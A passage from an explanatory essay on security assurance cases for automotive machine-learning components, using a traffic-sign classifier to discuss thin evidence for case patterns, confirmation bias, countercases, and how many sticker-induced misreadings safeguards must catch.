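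Research on that question is thin. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, systematically reviewed the academic literature and analysed 51 papers in depth. Many discussed why security cases matter and when to use them, but few gave practitioners concrete help building and maintaining them. Existing methods lacked adequate validation and tool support.

The evidence for patterns is no better. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) examines ten studies on patterns for security cases, six of which created their own. Some patterns were based on security standards and one on lessons from security incidents, but none on earlier use of security cases in industry. A pattern may therefore be logical but require evidence that a carmaker cannot produce.

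Individual trials show that people can follow the patterns. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a machine-learning component in an emergency braking system for pedestrians. It counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the AMLAS process, so even one component takes a lot of paperwork. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops in 2020 to look for defeaters, with experts from Britain, the United States and Germany. They report that a wide audience received the templates well, but their next step was to try them on a specific vehicle.

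Wheeler notes that many real security cases are highly confidential, so outsiders can rarely check whether products with good cases were secure. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment. They could plant ten errors in the evidence about the sign classifier, give that evidence to one group of reviewers as a GSN case and to another as a folder of reports, and count the errors each group finds.

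*LLMs as Judges* (2025) works towards automatic review by giving language models the rules for each GSN element. Such software could plausibly detect a goal that isn't written as a claim. It is harder to detect that the testers never tried an attack with a projector, because nothing in the diagram breaks a rule.

### Confirmation bias

A more basic objection is that people who build a case for a conclusion tend to find support for it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in a way that strengthens one's prior beliefs, a natural concern with assurance cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) goes further and describes building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. Developers who write cases for their own systems may aim to demonstrate safety instead of finding out whether the system is safe.

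The test results in the section on attack potential show how this could happen without a false statement. In that illustration, cars misread signs with strips of black tape on 3 of 300 approaches, or 1%. An author under pressure could put this result under G2.2, note that 1% is below 1.4%, and calculate 7,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 7 uncaught misreadings per sign. The case would look complete. (A careful reviewer would object even to this, since 3 in 300 is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of about 2.6%.)

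The same laboratory also tested a printed sticker, which cars misread on 35% of approaches. The sticker scored 8 points, well within C2, and would cause 7,000 × 0.35 × 0.1 = 245 uncaught misreadings, more than 24 times the limit.

Defenders of assurance cases have several replies:

- Outside reviewers can look for what the author left out. *Assurance 2.0* considers competent and diligent ones a good defence, but they usually join only periodically and mostly towards the end, when the carmaker may already have a launch date.
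- The author can search for defeaters from the start and record each one with its answer. The record lets a reviewer see which doubts the team considered, although a biased team may write down only the doubts it can answer.
- Part of the evidence can come from people with the opposite aim. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) builds its arguments on earlier analyses whose purpose was to show that hazards exist. Attack tests have the same advantage, provided the author cannot choose which of them to cite.
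- Somebody can write a *countercase*, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim.

The countercase seems the best fit for attacks, because its author and an attacker are both looking for a way to make the system fail. For the sign classifier, its top goal would be "An attacker within the limits of C2 can cause more than 10 uncaught harmful misreadings of one sign". The author would need just one successful route, and the sticker result is enough. If the carmaker's own safety team writes the countercase, the bias may return, so the job should go to people who gain nothing from the launch. They also have to stay within C2 and C3, because without those limits they could always make the classifier fail, for example by covering the sign with a black bag.

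*Assurance 2.0* warns of the opposite danger too. Excessive caution can lead to cases full of unnecessary evidence, and even to the rejection of good systems. A classifier that fails G2 might still be part of an acceptable car, so the carmaker should next see whether G4 can make up the difference. With the 35% sticker, the limit of 10 leaves these choices:

| Altered sign stays up for | Safeguards must catch at least |
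|---|---|
| Seven days | 99.6% of misreadings |
| One day | 97.2% |
| About seven hours | 90% |

If none of these is realistic, the carmaker can improve the classifier, add a second source such as a reliable map, or stop using the sign reader for stop warnings. It can also raise the limit of 10, but then C4 must contain a reason for the new limit that does not depend on the test result.
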